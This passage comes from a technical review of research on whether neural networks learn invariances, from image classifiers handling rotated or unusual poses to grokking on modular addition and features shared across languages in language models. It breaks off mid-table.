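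Ordinary networks share the problem to varying degrees. Brendel and Bethge scrambled images with an algorithm that roughly preserves local features but destroys the overall shape. The accuracy of VGG-16, a standard classifier, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find the scrambled images much harder to recognize.

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) devised a cleaner test in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They generated pairs of pictures in which the same 16 square patches form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A model scores a point only if it names both pictures correctly. A perfect bag-of-parts model would score zero because it would give both pictures the same label. BagNet, whose patches overlap the seams between squares, scored near the chance level of about 1%.

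The other models in the set of 86 ranged from almost no sensitivity to arrangement to nearly human performance. Two vision transformers of the same size had similar accuracy on ImageNet, 76.35% and 74.96%, but scored 23.61% and 77.78% on the anagrams. The first had learned from ImageNet labels and the second from pictures paired with text.

Whether training penalises a bag of parts depends on the data. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* (2022) found that a network can classify one set of animal photographs by local texture alone, but must combine distant features to classify sketches. A bag of parts should therefore do unusually well on dogs, which makes the dog-head circuit in InceptionV1 more surprising.

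### Removing a part and comparing activations

Testing a network on held-out and jumbled inputs can distinguish some of the designs, but success on upside-down dogs would be consistent with several of them. Experimenters can also intervene inside the network, for example by deleting the left-facing pathway, which no one has yet done in the dog-head circuit. A bag of parts has no such pathway, and deleting its nose detector should weaken the response to heads in every pose.

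Doshi and colleagues ran an experiment of this general kind on DINOv2, a vision transformer that scored well on the anagrams. Its tokens are patches of the image. When, in one of the middle layers, the researchers let each patch attend only to its close neighbours, the score fell sharply. When they blocked the neighbours and left only more distant patches, the score hardly changed. So DINOv2 combines information across the whole object, although the experiment does not show whether it does so case by case.

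Another approach is to transform the input and measure how the activations change. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, used two scores based on correlations between activations. The invariance score compares a feature's response to a rotated image with the same feature's response to the original. The equivariance score compares it with the response of every feature in the layer to the original and keeps the best match. A network that uses rotated copies of a feature should score low on invariance and high on equivariance. Small convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits showed this pattern in their early and middle layers. Smaller networks also tended to learn more equivariance, at least for shifts in position, which suggests that equivariance is a way to save space.

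Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured something more local. The Lie derivative is the rate at which a network's output departs from perfect equivariance as the input begins to shift or turn:

L(f) = d/dt [g(t)⁻¹ f(g(t)x)] at t = 0,

where g(t) is, for example, a rotation by an angle t. For an invariant output the g(t)⁻¹ drops out, and L(f) is simply how fast the output changes. The errors of successive layers add up, after allowing for how much later layers amplify or shrink them, so the method can trace a failure to particular layers.

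The two methods give different rankings. Gruver and colleagues found that trained vision transformers are often more equivariant to shifts than convolutional networks, while Bruintjes and colleagues found the reverse. Gruver and colleagues tested how the network's output responds to tiny shifts, whereas Bruintjes and colleagues tested how its internal features respond to larger ones. A low Lie derivative also doesn't show whether the output would stay the same for the upside-down dog, because researchers average the derivative over ordinary photographs. A low average shows only that the output is stable near the upright position. If the derivative were zero for every possible image, the network would be invariant to all rotations.

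### Invariance from augmented data

The most common way to make a network invariant is data augmentation, adding transformed copies of the training images with the same labels. To test whether the resulting invariance holds for other kinds of image, Kvinge and colleagues compared networks trained on rotated digits with networks that had eight rotations built in, using images unlike the digits. The internal features of the augmented networks were far more stable than those of untrained networks and nearly as stable as those of the built-in design, but their final predictions were less stable than the built-in design's. They conclude that learned invariance generalises mildly, and that a built-in symmetry may be safer when invariance is critical.

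*Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (Gerken and Kessel, 2024) proves a theoretical exception for the average prediction of many networks that differ only in their random starting weights. If the networks are infinitely wide and the augmentation includes every transformation in a finite set, such as the eight rotations, this average is exactly equivariant on all inputs, including ones unlike the training data.

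The reason resembles the earlier algebra for the circle detector. In this limit, the prediction for a new image is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend on how similar the new image is to each training image. The similarity stays the same when both images turn together. Turning only the new image therefore moves each weight to another rotated copy of the same training image, and all the copies have the same label, so the prediction does not change. The individual networks are not equivariant, and real ensembles are finite, so the result holds only approximately for them.

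### When equivariance must run through every layer

*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under one main condition, if a network as a whole respects a symmetry, each of its layers does too. The layers then can't behave irregularly in ways that happen to cancel out. The condition, identifiability, is that the only ways to change the weights without changing what the network computes are trivial, such as renumbering the neurons in a layer. Networks with unused or duplicate neurons also qualify if they meet the condition once those neurons are removed.

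A mirror flip shows how the proof works. Suppose a network gives the same output for every image and its mirror image. Flipping the input has the same effect as leaving it alone and flipping the weights of the first layer, so the network with flipped weights must compute the same function as the original. By identifiability, the two sets of weights differ only in how the neurons are numbered. Every first-layer filter is therefore either symmetric or has a mirrored partner in the same layer, and flipping the image swaps the partners' activations. The same reasoning extends to the later layers.

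Shahverdi and colleagues illustrated this by training small networks on photographs, with a penalty for responding differently to a photograph and its mirror image. When the first layer used tanh, a smooth alternative to the ReLU that also allows sign flips, most of its filters were symmetric or had a mirrored partner, sometimes with the signs reversed.

The theorem helps reconcile two earlier findings. Kvinge and colleagues reported that networks trained with data augmentation do not learn equivariant layers, but their main measure was based on the assumption that rotating the image rotates each feature's activation map in place, so it would miss a rotation that swaps one feature for another. Bruintjes and colleagues searched across all the features and found that some were rotated copies of others.

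Mirrored detectors are therefore weak evidence about which design a network uses, since any identifiable network that is exactly invariant to flips must have either mirrored pairs or symmetric features. The theorem also does not determine whether the network merges the two poses early or late. Researchers have not established identifiability for deep ReLU networks such as InceptionV1, and the theorem does not cover skip connections, which carry the residual stream in language models. It applies to upside-down dogs only if the network already responds to them as it does to upright ones.

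### Modular addition: from memorised cases to a general rule

The best-understood example of a network that stops relying on separate cases is one trained on modular addition, where totals wrap around as they do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. Each number enters the network as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 4 comes after 3. The network sees some of the possible sums with their answers and has to work out the rest.

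In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps, but took close to a million steps to do the same on the other half. They were the first to describe this late jump from memorising to generalising, which they called "grokking".

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a one-layer transformer had learned for addition modulo 113. The network places each number on a circle by computing its sine and cosine, as if it were a position on a clock. It then uses the identity

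cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and the matching one for the sine to add the two angles. Each possible answer c gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

With one circle, the correct answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours. On a 12-hour clock with steps of 30 degrees, the correct answer to 10 + 3 is 1, which scores cos 0° = 1, while its neighbours 0 and 2 score cos 30° = 0.87. Adding a second circle, on which each step is 150 degrees, widens the gap. The correct answer now scores 1 + 1 = 2, its neighbours score 0.87 − 0.87 = 0, and the best wrong answers, 3 and 11, score 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the lead grows from 0.13 to 1. Nanda and colleagues found five such frequencies in their network. Removing any one of them made the network's predictions markedly worse, whereas removing everything except the five made them better.

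The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. For about 1,400 passes through the data, it only memorised them. The circles formed over the next 8,000 passes, while accuracy on new pairs stayed low. Nanda and colleagues could detect this change because deleting the five frequencies increasingly damaged performance on the training pairs. Accuracy on new pairs jumped last, as the network lost its memorised answers. The cause appears to be weight decay, a training rule that continually shrinks all weights and so favours solutions that work with smaller ones. Without weight decay or some other pressure towards simplicity, the networks did not grok.

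He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, observed two kinds of invariance in one training run. Their network starts by adding the representations of its two inputs, so it cannot distinguish 3 + 5 from 5 + 3. While it was still memorising, it answered the training pairs perfectly and, because of this built-in symmetry, their swapped versions too. It failed on all other new pairs until it learned the general rule.

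Even here, correct answers do not show which method a network uses. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that some networks average the positions of the two numbers on the circle instead of adding their angles. This fails when the numbers lie opposite each other, because their average is then at the centre. The network therefore combines several circles that fail on different pairs. When the researchers kept only one circle, accuracy fell to 32.8%, with total failure at particular differences between the two numbers. So an intervention that harms only some inputs does not prove that a network stores separate cases, because a general rule with a missing part can fail in the same way.

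Memorising is like an extreme union over cases, with an entry for every pair in the training data and nothing for the rest. Training replaced it with a rule that also covers pairs the network never saw, so training can produce something other than a union. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric rule when the numbers are pictures. But modular addition has an exact, compact rule to find. On a less regular formula, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, Power and colleagues' network only memorised, even when trained on 95% of the table. *Omnigrok* (2022) found that grokking on ordinary data, such as handwritten digits, was weaker and occurred only in an unusual set-up.

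The new pairs were also less unfamiliar than an upside-down dog, because each of the 113 numbers appeared about 68 times in the training data and only the combinations were missing. If a number had never appeared, the network would have had no way to learn where on the circle it belongs.

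## Whether an invariance learned on some cases extends to unseen ones

Training data rarely covers every kind of object equally well. A collection of photographs may show cups from every angle but bathtubs only from the front. A network trained on it can learn to recognise a cup from any angle. It should also recognise a bathtub from behind if what it learned applies to objects in general, but it will probably fail if what it learned applies only to cups.

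Networks trained on modular addition extended their rule to pairs of numbers missing from the training data. Results for image classifiers are mostly less encouraging, though they depend on what researchers leave out of the training data and how they measure success.

### Less invariance for rarer characters

Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, used a collection of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes and made the class sizes very unequal, from 4,828 training images in the largest to 5 in the smallest. They then made three versions of the data, transforming each image once, at random. They rotated the characters in the first version, changed the brightness of the background in the second, and thickened or thinned the strokes in the third. These changes work the same way for every character, so a network could in principle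 learn to ignore them on the common characters and then ignore them on the rare ones too.

To measure invariance, they compared the probabilities that a classifier assigns to the classes before and after a transformation. If pⱼ is the probability of class j for the original image and qⱼ its probability for the transformed one, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

D = Σ pⱼ log(pⱼ / qⱼ),

where the sum runs over all classes. It is zero when the two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose there are only two classes, and a rotation changes their probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4. Then D = 0.9 log(1.5) + 0.1 log(0.25) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226. The expected KL divergence is the average of D over many images and random transformations, so a lower value means more invariance. Zhou and colleagues calculated it separately for each class, on images they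 had kept out of training.

For all three transformations, the networks were most invariant on the largest classes and less invariant the smaller the class. The researchers repeated the experiment with 30 random choices of which characters were common, so a few difficult characters cannot explain the trend. The measure does not test selectivity, so a classifier that gave every image the same probabilities would get zero, the best possible score. This gap could explain the trend only if the networks were least selective on the characters they had seen most.

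When the networks saw all the classes equally often in the later part of training, they became more invariant overall, but they were still much less invariant on the rare characters. This makes sense, because repeating the same five images does not show them at any new angles. In another experiment, every class had the same number of original characters, but the larger classes had more transformed copies of them. The networks were again less invariant on the smaller classes. Variety in other classes is apparently a poor substitute for variety within a class, so Zhou and colleagues then trained a second network to generate the missing variety.

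### A digit the network never sees upright

The rarest characters in that experiment lacked nearly everything a classifier could learn from. In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) removed much less. They rotated handwritten digits to eight angles, 45 degrees apart, and trained networks on every combination of digit and angle except one. If they left out upright 5s, for example, the network saw 5s at the seven other angles and the other nine digits at all eight. They then tested whether it recognised an upright 5.

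They tried this with each of the ten digits and three kinds of network: a plain multilayer network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer. All three did about as well on new images of the kinds included in training as on the training images, but considerably worse on the missing pose. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help, so there was no late jump in accuracy like the one in modular addition. Adding more angles helped, and with enough of them the networks classified the missing pose correctly.

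The improvement was gradual, which suggests that the networks relied on resemblance to training images. Such a network should do better when the gap is small, because the nearest training image then looks more like the missing one. If the networks had learned that rotation never changes a digit, they should have done about as well with a gap of 45 degrees as with a gap of 10.

As in modular addition, only a combination was missing from the training data. The network had seen 5s and upright digits, but no upright 5s. The outcome may have differed because the numbers in modular addition are arbitrary symbols, so comparing a new pair with similar-looking ones doesn't help. Images of digits do look alike, and a network that relies on this already gets nearly all the ordinary test images right, so a more general rule would help little.

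### Why closely spaced poses help

Perin and Deny explain their result with the theory of infinitely wide networks, which Gerken and Kessel's proof also uses. Such a network predicts the label of a new image from its similarity to the training images, a method called kernel regression. The network's architecture fixes the measure of similarity, and training does not change it.

The simplest case has one handwritten 4 and one handwritten 7, each rotated to the same number of evenly spaced angles. The label is +1 for every image of the 4 and −1 for every image of the 7. We remove one image and predict its label from the rest. The calculation has three steps.

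1. Put the similarity of every pair of images into a table K, the Gram matrix. Turning two images by the same angle leaves their similarity unchanged, so for each digit the entries depend only on the difference in angle. Now list the images alternately: a 4, a 7, the next pose of the 4, the next pose of the 7, and so on. If each image is equally similar to its two neighbours in the list, and both digits change equally fast as they turn, then each row of K is the row above shifted by one place. A matrix with this pattern is circulant.

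2. Multiplying a circulant matrix by a wave, a list of numbers that rises and falls at a steady frequency, only rescales the wave. The scaling factor λ is the eigenvalue for that frequency. The slowest wave is constant, and the fastest alternates between +1 and −1. The labels in the list also alternate between +1 and −1, so they are exactly the fastest wave. Call its eigenvalue λ_N.

3. In kernel regression, the error on a removed image i is (K⁻¹y)ᵢ / (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ, where y is the list of labels. Because y is the fastest wave, K⁻¹y = y/λ_N. Every diagonal entry of K⁻¹ equals the average of 1/λ over all frequencies. The size of the error is therefore

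ε = (1/λ_N) / (average of 1/λ).

This is the formula in Perin and Deny's Proposition 4. Since the labels are +1 and −1, the predicted label has the correct sign whenever ε is below 1.

With two poses of each digit, we can work this out by hand. Let a be the similarity between the two poses of the same digit, b the similarity between images of different digits, and 1 the similarity of an image to itself. The first row of K is then 1, b, a, b. Its eigenvalues are 1 + a + 2b, 1 − a (twice) and 1 + a − 2b, and the last is λ_N.

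| Similarity of two poses of one digit (a) | Similarity of different digits (b) | Error ε | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.51 | Wrong |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.95 | Barely right |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.43 | Right |

In the top row, the missing image looks more like the other digit than like its own digit in the other pose. This happens with real digits too. Perin and Deny remark that an upside-down 4 may look more like a 6 than like an upright 4. In the middle row, the two digits are easier to tell apart, which raises λ_N and so reduces the numerator. In the bottom row, the two poses are more alike, so 1 − a is small, its inverse is large, and the denominator increases. With many closely spaced poses, many eigenvalues become small in this way, and the error keeps falling.

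If a = 1, the symmetry is built in and the architecture treats the two poses as identical. Then 1 − a is zero, the average of its inverse is infinite, and the error vanishes, so success is guaranteed however different the two poses look. In every other case, the prediction depends on how similar the images are. Training on the 7 in every pose gives the network no information about how a 4 changes when it turns.

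Real digits do not fit the circulant pattern, so Perin and Deny averaged the entries of K to make it circulant, a step they admit nothing justifies in advance. The predicted errors still followed the actual ones closely for plain networks. In an extended version with 13 examples of each of the ten digits, the predicted accuracy rose with the number of angles much as it did in an ordinary trained network. The predictions were less accurate for a convolutional network that averages each feature over the whole image. That network made very small errors on rotated digits even though its design does not include rotation. Perin and Deny speculate that it detects local details that rotated copies share, which would make it something like a bag of parts.

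A more serious limitation is that the theory keeps the measure of similarity fixed. Real networks change it as they learn features, and Perin and Deny accept that some of them may learn a symmetry this way. Their conclusion that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning symmetries from data is well supported for small networks and rotated digits, but it is a conjecture for large networks trained on photographs.

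Perin and Deny's result also does not contradict Gerken and Kessel's proof about equivariant ensembles. The proof assumes that every training image comes with all of its rotated copies, but Perin and Deny deliberately left out some of the rotated copies for one digit.

### Networks that did extend an invariance to new objects

Biscione and Bowers (2021) got a much more positive result in *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training*. They trained seven standard convolutional networks on computer-generated images of three-dimensional objects from 10 classes, such as buses, bottles and tables. For each network, the training images varied randomly in one way: position, rotation within the image, size, brightness, contrast or viewpoint. They then tested each network on 10 new classes, such as chairs and guitars.

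Each trial compared a network's last-layer activations for a target object with those for five candidates, one of which was the same object under another random change of the same kind. The network scored a point if its activations for the target were most similar to those for the correct candidate. Guessing would score 20%. The networks scored about 90% for every change except viewpoint, where they scored about 70%. On photographs of real objects, the score for viewpoint fell to about 60%.

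A network could also give similar activations to everything, so the researchers used a second measure that corrects for this. If I is the average similarity between two versions of the same object and U the average similarity between different objects, the corrected score is

(I − U) / (1 − U).

With I = 0.9 and U = 0.8, the score is only 0.5, because most of the apparent invariance is general insensitivity. By this measure too, the trained networks were strongly invariant on new classes. Networks trained without transformations represented a car turned by 90 degrees and a horse turned by 5 degrees very similarly.

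Training on five objects from each class, 50 in all, surprisingly worked about as well as training on 500 from each. The kind of variation mattered much more. Training on rotation, for example, did not help with changes of size, and learning carried over only between brightness and contrast. Apart from that pair, a network needs separate experience of each kind of change. These results agree with Zhou and colleagues' finding that the variety of transformations matters more than the number of original images.

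Several differences in design could explain why these networks succeeded where the others failed:

- **What the researchers measured.** Biscione and Bowers compared internal activations, while the other two experiments looked at the network's final answers. An upright 5 might produce much the same features as a tilted one and still get the wrong label, because the output layer never learned to connect those features with "5" in upright images.
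- **What competed with the missing case.** Perin and Deny's networks saw nine other digits upright, so training linked many upright shapes to other labels. Biscione and Bowers's new classes had no labels at all, and the correct candidate only had to beat four others.
- **How densely the training covered the changes.** Biscione and Bowers rotated objects by random amounts across the full circle, whereas Perin and Deny used eight fixed angles in their main experiment. By Perin and Deny's own account, denser coverage should help.
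- **Whether the network saw one object in several forms.** Biscione and Bowers transformed the same objects repeatedly, while Zhou and colleagues transformed each character only once in their main experiment. This cannot be the whole explanation, because in their other experiment the larger classes did contain several versions of the same drawing, and the networks were still less invariant on the smaller classes.

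Applying both measures to the same network would show how much the choice of measure matters. Biscione and Bowers avoided a classification test because it would have required retraining the networks on the new classes, which can erase an invariance they have already learned. So an invariance can exist in a network's features without helping the network classify.

Viewpoint is probably the hardest change to generalize across because one view, such as the front of a face, does not contain everything needed to predict another, such as the profile.

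### People and networks with objects in unusual poses

These experiments used small networks, and larger ones trained on far more photographs might do better. *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2023) was an early test of this, using 38 networks and images of 17 objects rendered at many orientations. Accuracy averaged 29.5 percentage points lower for unusual poses than for upright ones. The best network, trained on 300 million images, lost only 14.5 points, and networks with very large training sets generally did better than the rest.

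The best network had also trained on artificially rotated and distorted images, and it beat models trained on 3.6 billion photographs without those changes, so the size of the training set did not fully explain the results. The network performed very well on images rotated as a whole, but less well on images of objects turned in depth, which the artificial changes did not imitate.

When Abbas and Deny changed both the pose and the size of an object, a network's accuracy fell further than for either change alone, usually to about the product of the two separate accuracies. For example, a network that is right 90% of the time for unusual poses and 80% for unusual sizes would be right about 72% of the time for both together. Combining changes also makes it harder for training data to cover every case, since ten poses, ten sizes and ten kinds of lighting make 1,000 combinations.

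Those networks are now several years old, and Abbas and Deny had no precise human scores to compare them with. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) collected such scores in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They showed 147 images of objects without backgrounds, such as a cannon or a corkscrew, to 24 people and a range of models, and asked them to choose between two names for each object, so guessing would give 50%.

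| Viewer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the networks, because the researchers chose nearly half of the unusual poses from those that another network, EfficientNet, had misclassified. On the poses that EfficientNet got right, people were still almost perfect, while the five image classifiers averaged 80%.

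When people had 40 milliseconds to look at each picture, they did about as badly as the image classifiers but tended to fail on different pictures. All the classifiers mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, probably because of the stretcher's thin legs, while most people got it right. People had more trouble with a jellyfish whose outline resembled a lampshade. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people rely more on overall structure and the networks more on details.

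People benefit from extra time. They may use it to transform the image towards a familiar pose, as in the standard-pose design. This would fit psychologists' earlier finding that people take longer to name an object the further it is from upright. But Ollikka and colleagues also consider simpler explanations, such as people gathering more evidence from a noisy signal or moving their eyes from one part to another.

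Gemini's result is the hardest to interpret. It matches people given unlimited time, so a network can evidently do this task very well. Gemini might have learned a more general way to handle pose, or it might have trained on many more unusual views. It might even have trained on these objects, whose three-dimensional models were available online. Ollikka and colleagues could not tell which, since Google had published little about Gemini's training.

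Two studies of image encoders, networks that turn pictures into features for other systems, suggest that training data still matters a good deal. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues, 2024) separates views that hide an object's shape, such as a painting seen edge-on, from views that are simply rare. On one set of household objects, CLIP, an encoder trained on pictures paired with text, had the correct label among its top five guesses for 69% of ordinary views, 43% of rare views and 3% of views that hide the shape.

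Nobody can recognise a painting from its edge, so the last figure does not show a failure to generalise. The rare views are more informative. Across nine encoders, the views that hid an object's shape overlapped moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect overlap), but the other troublesome views hardly overlapped at all (0.12). If those views were difficult in themselves, all the encoders should do poorly on much the same ones. The low overlap suggests that each encoder has its own gaps, though the researchers sorted the views by automatic clustering, which is only roughly accurate.

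Some newer encoders lose much less when the viewpoint changes. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (Lilova, Bibo and colleagues, 2025) tested how well seven encoders could mark which pixels belonged to an object, using labelled examples from other angles. The easy test provided examples from four angles, while the extreme test provided examples from only one and used test views up to 90 degrees away. From the easy test to the extreme one, the score of DINOv3, the best encoder, fell from 0.81 to 0.77, and the score of TIPS fell from 0.67 to 0.46. The test views were missing from the labelled examples, but the huge collection of images DINOv3 had trained on may well have included similar objects from every side.

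### Whether current models can work out a rotation

If a model has a general rule for rotation, it might also be able to estimate how far an object has turned, or predict what the object will look like after a turn. Several recent benchmarks test vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, on tasks like these.

In *Rotated, but How Far?*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested 12 such models on pairs of photographs of household objects. On average, the models were 87.8% accurate at telling whether an object had turned, but 40.5% accurate at telling whether the turn was small, medium or large. Guessing would give 33.3% on the size question, and people scored 88.9%. GPT-5.4, the best model overall, scored 53.1% on that question. It picked the correct view after a described rotation only 37.5% of the time, compared with 87.2% for people. GPT-5.4 is no longer OpenAI's newest model,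 so the strongest systems may now do better.

When the researchers asked three of the models for an exact angle, over 90% of the answers were 0, 90 or 180 degrees, even with the pictures removed. But linear probes on the models' activations estimated the rough size of the rotation considerably better than the models' answers did. The models encoded more about the rotation than they used, so a wrong answer does not show that the information was missing.

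Predicting the result of a rotation is even harder. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine small open models on strings of characters that turn into other readable strings when upside down, as 66 turns into 99. Most of the models could read both versions almost perfectly, but when shown only the original and asked for the upside-down version, the best model was right 6% of the time. The models also did badly when given the string as text instead of a picture, so part of the difficulty isn't visual.

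Other tests support the same conclusion. In *RotBench* (2025), leading models could usually tell that a photograph was upside down but had great difficulty telling a 90-degree rotation from a 270-degree one. *Lost in Space?* (2026) reports that most models fail at relating two camera views rather than at identifying the objects in them. GPT-5 performed nearly perfectly when the prompt stated the full geometric rule, which suggests that it could apply the rule in words but did not derive it from the pictures.

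A change of view can also affect tasks that are not about rotation. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) tested how well models judge the progress of a task, such as a robot's, when the camera angle differs from that of the demonstration. Performance fell most in small and medium-sized models. GPT-5 ordered the stages as well as it did when the angles matched, but its estimates of progress became less accurate. In an example from *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026), Gemma-3 correctly described a herder with horses in an upright photograph, but described a grieving man with sheep when shown the same photograph rotated by 270 degrees. This single example is little evidence of how often such errors happen.

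The benchmarks remove one reason for inferring a general rule from high scores on unusual poses, because a model can name nearly every rotated object and still be unable to describe what rotation does. They don't prove that the models recognise objects by storing separate views. A network's image encoder might handle rotation by a general rule that its language component cannot use, much as people can recognise a friend's face from the side without being able to draw it.

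With more data, a network can reach such scores without learning a general rule. In Perin and Deny's experiment, the networks eventually classified the missing pose correctly, and the theory explains this solely by the pose's resemblance to nearby ones. Billions of photographs could fill the gaps between familiar views in the same way, and the model would look fully invariant on almost any test drawn from ordinary pictures. To tell the difference, researchers would need to test the model on newly designed objects in poses unlike any in the training data, and check whether accuracy falls as the pose gets further from the nearest familiar view.

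## Concepts shared across languages and wordings in language models

The same content can appear in English or Chinese, in the past or present tense, in a recipe or a contract, and in the words of different speakers. These variations are like pose in photographs, where the same dog can face left or right. But some variations affect whether a sentence is true, so a model can't safely ignore them. "I am the president" is true for one speaker and false for another, and adding the single word "not" to a sentence reverses its claim.

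Language is a convenient variation to study because a translation keeps the content and changes nearly everything else. "Small" and the French "petit" share no letters, so a network cannot recognise one by its resemblance to the other, as it can with images of a digit in two slightly different poses.

### The opposite of "small"

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024, completes the sentence 'The opposite of "small" is' in English, French and Chinese. The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It is trained to approximate what the model's neurons compute, with 30 million features of which only a few are active at a time. The researchers then estimated how strongly the active features influenced one another and the next word, and kept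 the strongest links.

Near the input, many features respond to particular words or to the language of the text. In the middle layers, features for smallness, opposites and largeness respond in all three languages. Separate features carry information about the language to later layers, such as one that responds to an opening quotation mark in French text. Near the output, the largeness and language features together produce a word for "large" in the right language.

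Lindsey and colleagues grouped 27 features as multilingual. Twenty of them were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified circuits, so the circuits are similar but not identical.

The researchers tested this account by suppressing one group of features in the model and activating another in its place.

| Part replaced | Source of the new features | Result |
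|---|---|---|
| Operation: opposite → synonym | An English prompt asking for a synonym of "small" | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Operand: small → hot | An English prompt about "hot" | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Language | A prompt in another language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

Features from an English prompt thus had the right effect in French and Chinese. However, the synonym features needed an unnatural strength. The experiment used six times their normal activation, and the answer changed at about four times in each language. The method also could not trace an important step in which the "opposite" features change the model's attention patterns. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their published examples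 from the successes.

The circuit seems to combine two of the designs from vision. At the input, it resembles a union over cases, since "small", "petit" and the Chinese word all excite the same later features. It then keeps concept and language as separate variables, much like a dog's identity and its pose. If this is right, the step from "small" to "large" should work for any word that excites the smallness features, but the network still has to learn which words those are.

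The "large" features also have stronger direct links to English words than to words in other languages. A shared concept therefore need not lead to the same answer in every language, which may be one reason a model's moral judgements can vary with the language of the question.

Features can also be shared across topics. One feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku responds when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, as in 36 + 59. It was also active in a table of astronomical observation times and in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the publication year, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year became 1998. The feature is general across topics but specific to one entry in a memorised table of single-digit sums.

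### Other models, and the effect of size

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on opposites without a transcoder or autoencoder. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, 54 prompts covering six words in nine languages, and looked at its individual neurons. Hundreds of neurons strongly tracked the language, and tens tracked the word or its general attribute, such as temperature. One neuron perfectly separated the prompts about "hot" from all the others. The shared concepts are therefore not an artefact of the transcoder. But Arora and colleagues found no single neuron for "opposite", and the concept may be spread over many neurons in this model.

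Lindsey and colleagues measured sharing more broadly by comparing the features active on paragraphs with those active on their translations. They divided the number of features active on both texts by the number active on either. If two texts activate ten features each and have six in common, the overlap is 6/14, or 0.43. Overlap was highest in the middle layers. It was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different writing systems.

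That comparison covers only two models, but other work has found a similar pattern. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) found that features for toxic text overlap somewhat more between languages in a model with 8 billion weights than in one with 1.7 billion. Sharing also depends on factors other than size. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured about 90% of features as shared between languages in Google's Gemma models. In Alibaba's Qwen models, the share is lower in the early layers and rises with depth.

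Models might share concepts simply by translating everything into English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested this by training small models on different mixtures of five languages. They scored each feature by how evenly it fired across the languages,

H = −(Σ pₗ log pₗ) / log 5,

where pₗ is the share of its activity in language l. A feature that fires in only one language scores 0, one that fires equally in all five scores 1, and one that divides its activity equally between French and German scores 0.43. In 12-layer models, the scores rose in the middle layers and fell again towards the output, even when the training data contained no English at all. A 4-layer model did not show this pattern, although it also had simpler training texts.

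Models do worse in some languages, which is surprising if the middle layers are shared. To find out why, Harrasse and colleagues gave a model extra training in Arabic, Chinese or German and looked at which features changed. Most of the change was in the late layers. Arabic also had a problem at the input, because the model received many words in small fragments and used its first few layers to put them back together. The model's weaknesses were mainly in turning words into shared concepts and turning those concepts back into words.

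Sharing also depends on the task. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) studied how models match verbs to their subjects in 29 languages, and found the most sharing where languages mark the same grammatical distinction. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) used unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". The circuits grouped first by sentence template and then by language, so wording can matter more than language.

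### Rare forms of the same sentence

Serbian offers an unusually clean test because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts text from one to the other without losing information.

In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) ran 300 sentences through Gemma 3 27B and used the same overlap measure as above to compare which sparse autoencoder features were active.

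| What differs between the two sentences | Average overlap |
|---|---|
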